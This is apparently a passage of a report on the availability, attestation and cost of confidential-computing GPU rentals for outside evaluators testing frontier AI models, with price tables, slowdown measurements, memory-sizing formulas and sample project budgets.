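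Amazon's system differs from NVIDIA's mainly in who signs the report. In confidential mode the chips sign it, so the cloud provider cannot simply write a false one. Amazon's hypervisor signs Amazon's report, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. The report also leaves out some of Amazon's own code. Two entries would normally record the first programs to run at start-up, but Amazon controls those programs and keeps the entries constant so that it can update the programs. Customers therefore cannot tell from the report when Amazon changes these programs.

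Amazon offers other grounds for trust. Its service terms forbid operator access, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and supported Amazon's claims. In 2026, Amazon introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, along with a machine-checked proof of about 330,000 lines that information cannot leak between them. The proof is unusually strong evidence about the code, but customers still have to take Amazon's word that a particular server is running it.

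Whether this would satisfy a developer depends mostly on where its weights already are. A developer that serves its model from Amazon's data centres already trusts Amazon with the weights, so the remaining risk is the evaluator, and Amazon's attestation addresses that risk about as well as NVIDIA's does. A developer that wants protection from Amazon itself would probably refuse. The evaluator also has to decide whether to trust Amazon with its tests, and would have good reason to hesitate if the model belonged to Amazon.

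AWS says that every instance built on Nitro has its protection, so machines with eight GPUs should have it too. Amazon would then be the only one of the three companies from which an evaluator could openly rent a large GPU machine with any form of attestation.

Amazon may still add NVIDIA's protection to its own. According to Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation*, the two companies promised in March 2024 to combine Nitro and Amazon's key management service with the encryption in Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights, among other things. More than two years later, AWS still did not include the combination in its description of its confidential computing.

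### Neoclouds and marketplaces

Verda, a European neocloud, has the clearest offer for large models. On 24 November 2026, its *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* listed confidential machines with eight B300s or eight B200s, available on demand or as spot instances, at hourly prices with no minimum term. No other provider here offers more memory in one confidential machine. Verda uses AMD's SEV-SNP, and customers can check the reports from AMD's and NVIDIA's chips with standard tools.

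Verda rents its B200s and B300s only in groups of eight, which is consistent with the rule for confidential containers in NVIDIA's *Supported platforms*. An evaluator that needs two B300s would have to pay for eight. Verda's single-GPU option is the RTX PRO 6000. Verda plans to offer confidential training across several servers but does not yet, and calls this a hard problem that the industry has yet to solve.

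Phala's marketplace for confidential GPUs, the *GPU TEE Marketplace*, offered one or two H100s, or up to eight H200s or B300s, on 29 November 2026. The shortest rental is 24 hours for H100s and H200s and 30 days for B300s. An evaluator running a two-day test on eight B300s would have to pay Phala for 30 days, but could stop renting from Verda after two days.

Some of the GPU counts that Phala lists need checking, because Hopper GPUs can be protected only singly or in groups of eight. A customer who orders two H100s may therefore receive two separate confidential machines, and an order for two to seven H200s may be split in the same way.

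Corvex (2026) announced on 3 March that it had put confidential computing into production on eight-GPU B200 servers, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs and Intel's service checking the attestation. The announcement came four months before NVIDIA published confirmation that the B200 supported this. But the claim comes from a company press release, and Corvex did not say how many GPUs a customer could rent, where or for how long.

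Tinfoil is another possible partner, since the platform it supplied for Pour Demain's experiment is closer to what an evaluator needs than a bare machine is. CoreWeave's confidential service was still a plan in October 2026. An evaluator with an account at Oracle, IBM or Alibaba would have to ask whether that provider rents GPUs in confidential mode.

Chip makers do not guarantee protection against sophisticated physical attacks on their processors, so it matters who operates the machine and where it is. This is a particular problem with a marketplace, and Phala lists regions without naming the data centre operators. The developer could require a named site and operator in the contract.

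### Who else wants these GPUs

Apple is probably the most demanding customer for confidential GPUs so far. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac, and Apple promises that nobody, including its own staff, can read them. Until 2026 the service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding requests would run on NVIDIA GPUs at Google Cloud.

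*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the machines as Blackwell GPUs with Intel processors and TDX. The only confidential Blackwell machine on Google's public list, the G4, has an AMD processor. So Google has built and is running a confidential Blackwell system that ordinary customers cannot order. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers, but they give no date. NVIDIA also confirms that the service uses Blackwell GPUs, but none of the three companies' announcements gives the number of GPUs.

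Apple takes precautions beyond confidential computing, and they show how much a careful buyer can ask of a cloud provider. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, among other components, and keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. A frontier developer could reasonably ask for the same before sending its weights to someone else's data centre, but few evaluators could pay for it or persuade a provider to agree.

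Apple will also let outside security researchers use live machines in a special research mode through its bug bounty programme. The access is meant for testing the service's privacy, but it is a rare case of a large company setting aside confidential GPU capacity for outsiders.

Other buyers sell privacy to their own customers. Vertebrae, whose product processes confidential work discussions, told Google that it needs signed proof from both the processor and the GPU. Duality uses confidential H100s for customers in healthcare, finance and government. Edgeless Systems, an early user on Azure, built a private service for running language models. The bank RBC wanted Azure's confidential GPUs to analyse sensitive customer data. These companies need capacity all year round, so a provider has reason to prefer them to an evaluator that wants eight GPUs for two weeks.

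AI developers are also potential buyers, because they want to protect their weights on other companies' hardware. OpenAI tested Whisper on Azure's confidential machines before the machines launched in 2024, and Cohere plans to use NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal. An evaluator could have to compete for machines with the developer whose model it wants to test. But a developer that already runs its model on confidential hardware has done much of the preparation for an outside evaluation.

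The largest group competing for these GPUs is ordinary AI customers, who have no interest in confidential mode. Providers decide whether to set up a server for confidential work, and they have little reason to do the extra setup while they can fill the server without it. In August 2026, Amazon quoted NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that demand was "running ahead of every forecast". He was talking about NVIDIA's business with Amazon as a whole, and he profits from the impression that his products are scarce.

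### How much of this is a shortage

The latest public lists from Microsoft and Google contained only single-GPU confidential machines, which is the documented obstacle to running large models there. NVIDIA already supports encrypted groups of eight B200s or B300s, but an evaluator could not get eight protected GPUs from either company through a higher quota or a longer wait. It would need a private arrangement. Google made one with Apple, which shows that it will do so for a large enough customer.

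Some of the restrictions that look like signs of shortage may have technical causes. Google accepts no reservations for any of its machines with Intel TDX, including those without a GPU, so its refusal to reserve the confidential A3 may not mean that it has too few. The fact that the confidential A3 is still in the same three zones is more suggestive of a shortage, though Google may have decided to expand the newer G4 instead. Microsoft's warning about quotas applies to Azure in general, not specifically to confidential GPUs.

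Some weaker evidence suggests real scarcity. Google recommends its flex-start procedure because it makes GPUs easier to obtain, so it evidently expects customers to have trouble getting them. Phala's 30-day minimum for B300s suggests that it can find customers willing to commit for a month. But Verda's spot offer suggests that it has spare capacity, since providers use spot rentals to fill machines that would otherwise stand idle. No provider publishes how many confidential GPUs it has or how long customers wait for them.

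Before agreeing dates with a developer, an evaluator could rent an eight-GPU machine for a few hours at modest cost, check the attestation with an open model and record how long it waited for the machine.

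## What confidential GPUs cost per hour

Providers charge little or nothing extra for confidential mode. Microsoft lists the same hourly price with and without it in the one region that allows a comparison, and Verda adds 2%. An evaluator can still pay several times the ordinary price for the same work, because encryption slows the GPUs and some providers rent out confidential machines only in large groups or for long periods.

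### The extra charge on the price list

The table compares each confidential machine with an ordinary one from the same provider, with the same GPU, region and type of rental. Comparing across providers would mostly measure the difference between the companies, since a confidential H100 costs $3.08 an hour at Phala and $6.98 at Azure. All prices are per GPU per hour.

| Provider and GPU | Rental | Confidential | Ordinary | Extra | As of (2026) |
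|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, H100, East US 2 | Pay-as-you-go, Linux | $6.98 | $6.98 | None | 7 November and 2 December |
| Verda, B300 | On-demand | $11.93 | $11.69 | 2% | 25 November |
| Verda, B300 | Spot | $5.96 | $5.85 | 2% | 25 November |
| Verda, B200 | On-demand | $9.32 | $9.14 | 2% | 25 November |
| Verda, B200 | Spot | $4.66 | $4.57 | 2% | 25 November |
| Verda, RTX PRO 6000 | On-demand | $2.78 | $2.73 | 2% | 25 November |
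| Google A3, H100 | Flex-start | Base price + $0.46 | Base price | $0.46 | 23 June |
| Google A3, H100 | Spot | Base price + $0.39 | Base price | $0.39 | 23 June |

The Azure prices come from CloudPrice's listings for the confidential machine and for the ordinary one, *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*, which has the same GPU, number of cores and memory. With Windows instead of Linux, both cost $8.82 an hour. The confidential machine lacks Azure's accelerated networking and handles 30,000 disk operations a second, against 100,000 for the ordinary one, but it has a larger temporary disk.

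East US 2 is the only region that CloudPrice names for both machines. The confidential machine costs $7.89 in Central US and South Central US, and the ordinary machine doesn't cost $7.89 in any of the 28 regions that offer it. So the two prices probably differ outside East US 2, if Azure sells the ordinary machine there, but either machine could be the more expensive one.

Some price trackers make confidential mode look expensive by mixing Linux and Windows prices. On 20 November, Cloud Mercato listed Windows prices for the confidential machine in South Central US ($9.73) and West Europe ($10.74), but Linux prices in the other two regions. The $10.74 matches CloudPrice's Windows price for its unnamed fourth region, so that region is almost certainly West Europe, with a Linux price of $8.90. Cloud Mercato's prices for a one-year commitment are 25% lower, at about $5.24 an hour in East US 2.

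Google publishes its charge for confidential mode separately from the base price. On 23 June, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* listed this charge at $0.98 per H100-hour on demand, $0.46 on flex-start and $0.39 on spot. The on-demand rate has no practical use because Google does not currently rent out the confidential A3 on demand. Google also charges for each processor core and each gigabyte of memory, but this would add only seven or eight cents for a machine the size of Azure's. The June list had no charge for the confidential G4, which was then a week into its preview.

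Google's surcharge is probably the highest of the three in percentage terms, though the exact figure depends on its base price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October. As a rough guide, Google's flex-start surcharge is about 17% of that.

Verda has the best matched pairs, because both prices appear in one list and the machines have the same number of processor cores and the same memory. The 2% surcharge applies to all three GPUs, on demand and on spot, and even to confidential machines without a GPU, so it looks like a fixed rule rather than a response to demand for particular chips. Verda also gives 2% off for a one-month commitment. If that discount covers confidential machines, a customer who rents for a month would pay no more than the ordinary on-demand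 price.

Phala lists only confidential machines, so its premium for confidential computing is unknown. On 29 November its prices per GPU-hour were $3.08 for an H100, $5.50 for an H200 and $8.50 for a B300 rented by the month. Reserving capacity reduced them to $2.38, $4.40 and $8.20.

For a large model, the price per gigabyte of GPU memory matters more than the price per GPU. Renting 100 GB for an hour cost about $7.40 on Azure's H100, $5.20 on Verda's B200, $4.50 on Verda's B300 and $3.90 on Phala's H200. Phala's B300 was cheapest, at about $3, but had a one-month minimum rental.

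### How much speed confidential mode costs

Most of the lost speed comes from the encrypted exchanges between the CPU and GPU, not from the calculations inside the GPU. The loss should therefore be small when each instruction gives the GPU a lot of work, and larger when the GPU gets many small tasks.

NVIDIA measured the effect on a B300 server with Intel's TDX by running Qwen 3.5 with confidential mode on and off. It varied the number of simultaneous requests and the prompt length, but every answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows the drop in tokens per second.

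| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA summarises the results as "up to 98%" of ordinary performance, but that is one of the better results, and the average across the 14 settings is about 96%. With short prompts, the loss grew as the number of requests rose to 128, although larger batches should have reduced it, and NVIDIA doesn't explain why. The test used recent changes to the software that serves the model, some of which NVIDIA made to reduce the slowdown from confidential mode. An evaluator with older software may lose more performance.

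*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an independent study on older hardware, found similar losses. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues rented the two Azure machines whose prices are compared above and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both. The confidential H100 produced 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, and the gap narrowed with larger batches and longer prompts. Azure charges the same for both machines in East US 2, so the only premium there comes from the lost speed. The work an ordinary machine does in an hour for $6.98 costs between $7.30 and $7.55 on the confidential one.

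In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 with Intel's TDX, using prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. The overhead in tokens per second was 62.8% at worst and fell to 35.0% as they increased the batch from 1 to 64 requests. Over the same range of batch sizes, the overhead in time between tokens was between 35.2% and 73.9%.

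These two sets of figures are consistent only if the first is a percentage of the slower, confidential speed, because a machine that needs 35% more time per token produces about 26% fewer tokens. On this reading, confidential mode cut output by 26% to 39%. The caption to the results suggests that the percentages refer to the ordinary speed, in which case the loss was greater.

The results of Schambach and colleagues match those of Chrapek and colleagues only in trend, although Schambach and colleagues describe them as similar. The short prompts and the fast GPU explain part of the difference, because each step finishes quickly and the fixed delay takes up more of the total time. The models cannot explain much of it, because they were nearly the same size. Software is a more likely cause. Schambach and colleagues used a January 2025 version of NVIDIA's serving software on a server with pre-production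 components.

The loss on a real evaluation will depend on the type of work. It is smallest for a long list of test questions, because the evaluator can send many at once. It is larger for reading activations, as Pour Demain's experiment on eight H200s showed. None of these tests covered fine-tuning, but Chrapek and colleagues expect a larger loss for training than for question answering, because training moves much more data between processor and GPU.

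Attestation takes very little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 seconds for the processor and GPU together, with the verifier on the same server. An evaluator that restarts an interrupted machine will lose far more time reloading the model weights.

Combining several cheap single-GPU machines would save little money because the link between them is too slow. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Network encryption could slow the link further.

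An evaluator might not need a GPU for a small model. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same Llama model in an enclave on recent Intel processors, which have circuits for the matrix calculations that AI models use. When handling one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the Intel processors. The costs evened out at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batch sizes with longer prompts. The result applies only to models of about this size. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.

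### The rental market in late 2026

Prices for ordinary GPUs have moved so much in 2026 that the date of a rental can affect its cost more than confidential mode does. The H100 price index from the research firm SemiAnalysis had fallen from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 at the end of 2025, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Supply then tightened, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026.

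Prices rose steeply through the spring and summer. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn, which tracks GPU rents. Between January and late October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35% for the H100. An evaluator renting a B200 in October would have needed more than twice its January budget, with or without confidential mode.

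Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, from an earnings call on 17 November. She said that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper GPUs were paying up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction. NVIDIA benefits from the belief that its chips hold their value, but the Ornn figures agree with her account.

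By the end of November, the trend had reversed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of that report, says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. It gives two reasons:

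- New US export controls left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market.
- Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres reduced demand from AI companies.

The figure of 30% to 40% came from a single unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？傳輝達晶片租金暴跌40％* (2026). Eugene Cheah, who heads a similar company called Featherless AI, described a smaller fall. He had just agreed leases of three to five years on B200s and B300s at up to 20% below the October average.

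Outside evaluators rent for days or weeks, so short-term prices matter more to them. These prices have fallen less. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and NOWnews reports a slight recovery afterwards. If Verda passed on that 8.8% drop, its confidential B200 would cost about $8.50 an hour instead of $9.32.

SpaceX, which now rents out GPUs, made the largest cut in short-term prices. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reported on 26 November that the company had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

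Analysts disagree about what the cut means. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites New Street Research, which thinks SpaceX only brought small customers' prices closer to what large ones already paid. If so, the cut still helps evaluators, who are small customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* notes that the wider fall in prices may be temporary or limited to one part of the market.

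Prices for confidential GPUs are not unusual for the market. Verda's confidential B300, at $11.93 an hour, falls within SpaceX's new range for ordinary Blackwell GPUs. Phala's confidential H100, at $3.08 an hour, cost less than the median advertised price of an ordinary H100, which EconoTimes put at $3.53 in mid-October from a sample of 34 providers.

They may also be able to pay less than the list price, since both Verda and Phala invite customers to ask for a quote. The $2.74 an hour that neocloud customers paid for an H100 was 22% below the advertised median, but the two figures come from different samples, so the gap does not measure a typical discount. Even a 5% discount would save more than Verda charges for confidential mode.

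### The price of a useful GPU-hour

The list price, the lost speed and the unused capacity combine into one figure:

**Effective price = (base price + surcharge) ÷ ((1 − share of speed lost) × share of rented GPUs used)**

If an evaluator rents eight B300s from Verda but needs only five, and encryption slows them by 2%, each useful GPU-hour costs about $19.48. That is the $11.69 base price plus the $0.24 surcharge, divided by 0.98 for the lost speed and by 0.625 for the idle GPUs. The surcharge and the lost speed each add about 2% to the price, while the three idle GPUs add 60%.

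Idle hours have the same effect as idle GPUs. If the provider requires a minimum rental, the last term in the formula becomes the share of the paid GPU-hours that the evaluator uses. The table applies the formula to several cases, assuming a 2% loss in each. With a 7.5% loss, the worst in NVIDIA's test, the prices would be about 6% higher.

| Rental | List price | Share of paid GPU-hours used | Price per useful GPU-hour |
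|---|---|---|---|
| Verda, eight B300s, all in use | $11.93 | 100% | $12.17 |
| Verda, eight B300s, five in use | $11.93 | 62.5% | $19.48 |
| Verda, eight B300s, two in use | $11.93 | 25% | $48.69 |
| Phala, eight B300s for a full month | $8.50 | 100% | $8.67 |
| Phala, eight B300s for a two-day test | $8.50 | 6.7% | $130.10 |

Some of this waste would occur without confidential mode. Verda rents ordinary GPUs in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a customer who needs five working together has to rent eight either way. But Verda requires confidential customers to rent eight even when four or fewer would be enough. Two ordinary B300s cost $23.38 an hour, while eight confidential ones cost $95.44, about four times as much. The 2% surcharge for confidential mode accounts for less than two dollars of the difference.

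An evaluator with a long list of questions can avoid most of that waste. If the model fits on two GPUs, the evaluator can load four copies and divide the questions among them. The job then takes about a quarter of the time and costs about as much as renting only two GPUs for the full period. This works less well when a researcher studies the model interactively, because the GPUs sit idle while they read the results and decide what to try next.

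Phala's 30-day minimum is harder to avoid. Its B300s cost 29% less per hour than Verda's, but the minimum makes Phala cheaper overall only for someone who needs the GPUs for more than about 21 days.

Spot rental lowers the hourly price, but interruptions can waste some of the hours. Verda's spot price is half its on-demand price, so it saves money unless interruptions destroy more than half of the work. Losing that much is unlikely when running test questions, because the evaluator can save each answer as it arrives, but the risk is greater for fine-tuning. Google's flex-start machines avoid these interruptions but require waiting in a queue, which a developer that has set aside staff for a particular week may not be willing to do.

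In most of these cases, restricted terms therefore cost researchers more than the list premium, often many times more. The exception is an evaluator that needs all eight GPUs and can rent them by the hour. It pays Verda's 2% premium and loses some speed, which together make confidential mode 3% to 10% more expensive than ordinary rental if NVIDIA's measurements hold for Verda's machines. NVIDIA tested with Intel processors and Verda uses AMD, so a short trial run with an open model would be worth paying for before the evaluator sets a budget.

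## What a project on a frontier-scale model would need

One server with eight B300s can hold a trillion-parameter model for question-and-answer tests, and renting the server in confidential mode costs about $16,000 a week. Running the same model at higher precision takes two servers, and full fine-tuning takes about eleven. In a short project, the staff will probably cost more than the GPUs.

### Counting the GPUs

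A large model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in GPU memory, with room left for working data. This gives the minimum number of GPUs:

**GPUs = parameters × bytes per parameter × (1 + allowance for working data) ÷ memory per GPU**

An evaluator rounds the result up to a whole number of GPUs, then up again to the group size the provider rents. Verda rents confidential B200s and B300s in nodes (single servers) of eight.

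The bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the developer stores the weights. Two bytes is common in training, and many developers compress the weights to one byte or less before serving customers. The allowance is mainly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests handled at once. An allowance of 30% is a reasonable assumption for ordinary test questions, but very long documents need more.

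Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at any moment. The GPUs must hold all 1.05 trillion because the model uses different parameters for different words. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 1,050 GB, and the allowance raises this to 1,365 GB.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | 4-bit file (793 GB with allowance) | One byte (1,365 GB) | Two bytes (2,730 GB) |
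|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| B300, nominal | 288 GB | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| B300, NVIDIA's board total | 262 GB | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The B300 has two rows because its published memory figures differ. Sellers usually quote 288 GB, as Phala's *TEE-ready GPUs for AI builders* does, but NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB for a board of eight, or about 262 GB each. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) labels the 288 GB as physical memory, so programs probably cannot use all of it. The lower figure is safer for planning. The difference doesn't change the bill in this example, because the evaluator has to rent eight or sixteen GPUs either way.

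AWS (2026) lists 1,440 GB of memory for eight B200s, or 180 GB each. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode reserves only about 0.7 GB per GPU. Mistral Large 4 therefore fits on eight B200s at one byte per parameter, with only 75 GB to spare beyond the allowance.

With a 30% allowance, the formula matches NVIDIA's stated requirements in each case for an earlier model, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the model runs on one node of B200s or H200s at one byte per parameter, needs 4-bit compression to fit on one node of H100s, and needs several nodes at two bytes per parameter.

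### Smaller files

A 4-bit file takes more than half a byte per parameter, because developers keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the compressed model at about 610 GB, or 0.58 bytes per parameter. NVIDIA compressed its 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, or 0.64 bytes per parameter. Budgeting for exactly half a byte per parameter could therefore leave a project one or two GPUs short.

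Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run the compressed version. Four B200s leave only 18% of their memory for working data, so the table gives five. On Verda's eight B300s, an evaluator would do better to load two copies of the model than to spread one copy over all eight GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's test, a 229-billion-parameter model ran on four B200s at 94% of the speed it reached on eight.

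Compression also changes the model. NVIDIA reports that its 4-bit version matches the original's accuracy on nearly every benchmark, but this doesn't show that a compressed model refuses the same dangerous requests. An evaluator who wants to know how the public version behaves should test it at the precision customers get, even if that is 4-bit.

### What fits on one node

The largest confidential group that outsiders can openly rent is eight GPUs, so a project often depends on whether its model fits on one node. The table reverses the formula to give the largest model that fits on each type of node, again with a 30% allowance. The 4-bit column assumes 0.6 bytes per parameter.

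| Node | Total memory | 4-bit | One byte | Two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 1.4 trillion | 870 billion | 430 billion |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion |
| Eight B300s | 2,100 GB | 2.7 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 810 billion |

The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists the sizes of several other open models. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, fits on eight B300s even at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, barely fits at one byte. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is too large for one node even in 4-bit form, unless the evaluator reduces the allowance to about 25%.

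Developers of closed models mostly keep these numbers secret, so an evaluator usually can't work out a project's cost before talking to the developer. The developer can say whether the model fits on eight B300s at the precision it uses, which reveals only an upper limit on its size. If the model doesn't fit, the evaluator knows before spending any money that the project needs hardware no provider openly rents out in confidential mode.

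### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs far more memory because the training software stores several numbers for every parameter it may change. With Adam, the most widely used training method, a typical setup uses two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient (which indicates how to adjust the weight), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two for answering questions. Mistral Large 4 would need 16.8 TB for these numbers and about 21.8 TB with the 30% allowance, which would take 84 B300s, or eleven nodes.

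No provider rents out a confidential group of GPUs that large. Even a rack of 72 GB300s, with a nominal 21 TB of GPU memory, would fall slightly short.

A common way around the problem is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If the add-on has 1% as many parameters as the model, training it takes about 170 GB of memory. With the model's weights at one byte per parameter and the 30% allowance, the total is about 1.6 TB, which fits on eight B300s. Long training texts would need more memory, and a small add-on may not bring out every ability that full fine-tuning would. Still, LoRA is the only kind of fine-tuning that an outside evaluator could realistically plan for a trillion-parameter model on confidential hardware today.

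Confidential mode also slows training more than it slows question answering. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s. They attribute all of it to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. With well-configured software, question answering on the same machine slowed by only 1% to 3%.

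### Three budgets

On 24 November 2026, Verda charged $11.92 per GPU-hour for a confidential B300. An eight-GPU node therefore cost $95.36 an hour, which is about $16,000 a week, $70,000 a month or $835,000 a year.

A week is enough to run a substantial set of test questions. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes 35 model tests that together processed 5.5 billion tokens. The tests took less than two weeks, mostly on five servers with 40 AMD and Intel chips. That works out to at most two days on one server per test, and each test included nearly 5,000 conversations. A trillion-parameter model could take longer, but a week leaves time to repeat the test.

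The evaluator must send many questions at once to finish in that time. According to Tom's Hardware, a preview of Mistral Large 4 used 200 million output tokens to complete the test suite of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. At the 116 tokens a second that the firm measured on Mistral's own service, sending one request at a time would take 20 days. Sending 20 at once would take a day if each ran at the same speed.

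The rental price is the only published figure in the three budgets below. The rest are assumptions that an evaluator should replace with its own:

- **Idle time:** the week-long and month-long projects need 25% more rental than planned, for setup, failed starts and restarts. The year-long project loses working time instead, because it already pays for every hour.
- **Staff:** each person costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. The projects employ two people for two months, three for four months and four for a year.
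- **Security review:** lawyers and independent experts check the agreement and the software in the enclave, for $25,000, $50,000 and $100,000.
- **Storage:** 5 TB of encrypted storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month for as long as the staff work on the project.

| Cost | One week of GPUs | One month of GPUs | One year of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | $16,000 | $70,000 | $835,000 |
| Idle time | $4,000 | $17,000 | Included |
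| Staff | $67,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Security review | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Storage | $1,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$113,000** | **$339,000** | **$1,741,000** |
| GPU share, with idle time | 18% | 26% | 48% |

Staff cost more than GPUs in the shorter projects because they work before the rental begins and after it ends, negotiating with the developer, preparing the tests, agreeing on the software and analysing the results. Even if each person cost half as much, the week-long project would spend about $33,000 on staff and $20,000 on GPUs. The budgets exclude the developer's costs, such as engineers' time for adapting the model.

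Some idle time is specific to confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that one job can leave a confidential GPU in a state that slows later jobs. In one early test, they measured a 16% loss when the true loss was 2%. They now restart the machine before each measurement.

An evaluator could lower the rental cost by choosing different hardware or terms. Eight confidential B200s at Verda cost about $12,500 a week, and Mistral Large 4 barely fits on them. Phala charges about $49,000 for eight B300s for 30 days, around $20,000 less than Verda. Its reserved price for a full year is about $575,000. An evaluator who can accept the 4-bit version could rent eight H200s from Phala for $7,400 a week, but the links between those GPUs are unencrypted.

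### Published evaluation costs and grants

Most published evaluations cost much less than a week on a confidential node. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) on eight benchmarks at about $800 in API fees. Renting eight B300s for a week costs twenty times as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs with nine models, a little over half the price of renting the node for a month. Both figures cover only computing, so they are comparable with the rental cost in the budgets, not with the totals.

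Developers' interfaces are cheaper because many customers share the same machines and pay only for what they use. At Mistral's list prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, all 5.5 billion tokens in the tests on 40 chips would have cost about $4,300. The same money pays for 45 hours on eight confidential B300s. To match the interface on price, the node would have to process about 34,000 tokens per second continuously. Renting its own node makes financial sense for an evaluator only when it needs something the interface doesn't offer, such as secret tests or access to activations.

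Costs through the interface can also be high. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a bill of more than $2,200 for running one expensive model once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming tasks with images. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs strain small academic groups, particularly when they use several models or benchmarks. A group that struggles with bills of a few thousand dollars could not pay for a confidential node from its ordinary budget.

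Research grants vary too much in size for one typical figure to be useful, so the examples here use round numbers. A $50,000 grant would pay for three weeks of rental and leave nothing for staff. A $250,000 grant would cover the week-long project twice but not the month-long project once. A $1 million grant would cover only two month-long projects, or little more than half of the year-long one. A university that already pays its researchers' salaries could do much more with the same grant, because without staff costs the month-long project comes to $139,000 and the week-long one to $46,000.

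### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the month-long budget. The first and fourth changes need several confidential nodes working together, which no provider offers yet, so their totals are hypothetical.

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on eleven nodes | $1,209,000 | +$870,000 |
| Reading activations throughout, 4.5 times slower | $644,000 | +$305,000 |
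| Two months' delay with all three staff on pay | $439,000 | +$100,000 |
| Two bytes per parameter, on two nodes | $426,000 | +$87,000 |
| Untuned software, 35% of speed lost | $382,000 | +$43,000 |
| No surcharge for confidential mode | $337,000 | −$2,000 |
| Spot rental at half price, without interruptions | $296,000 | −$44,000 |

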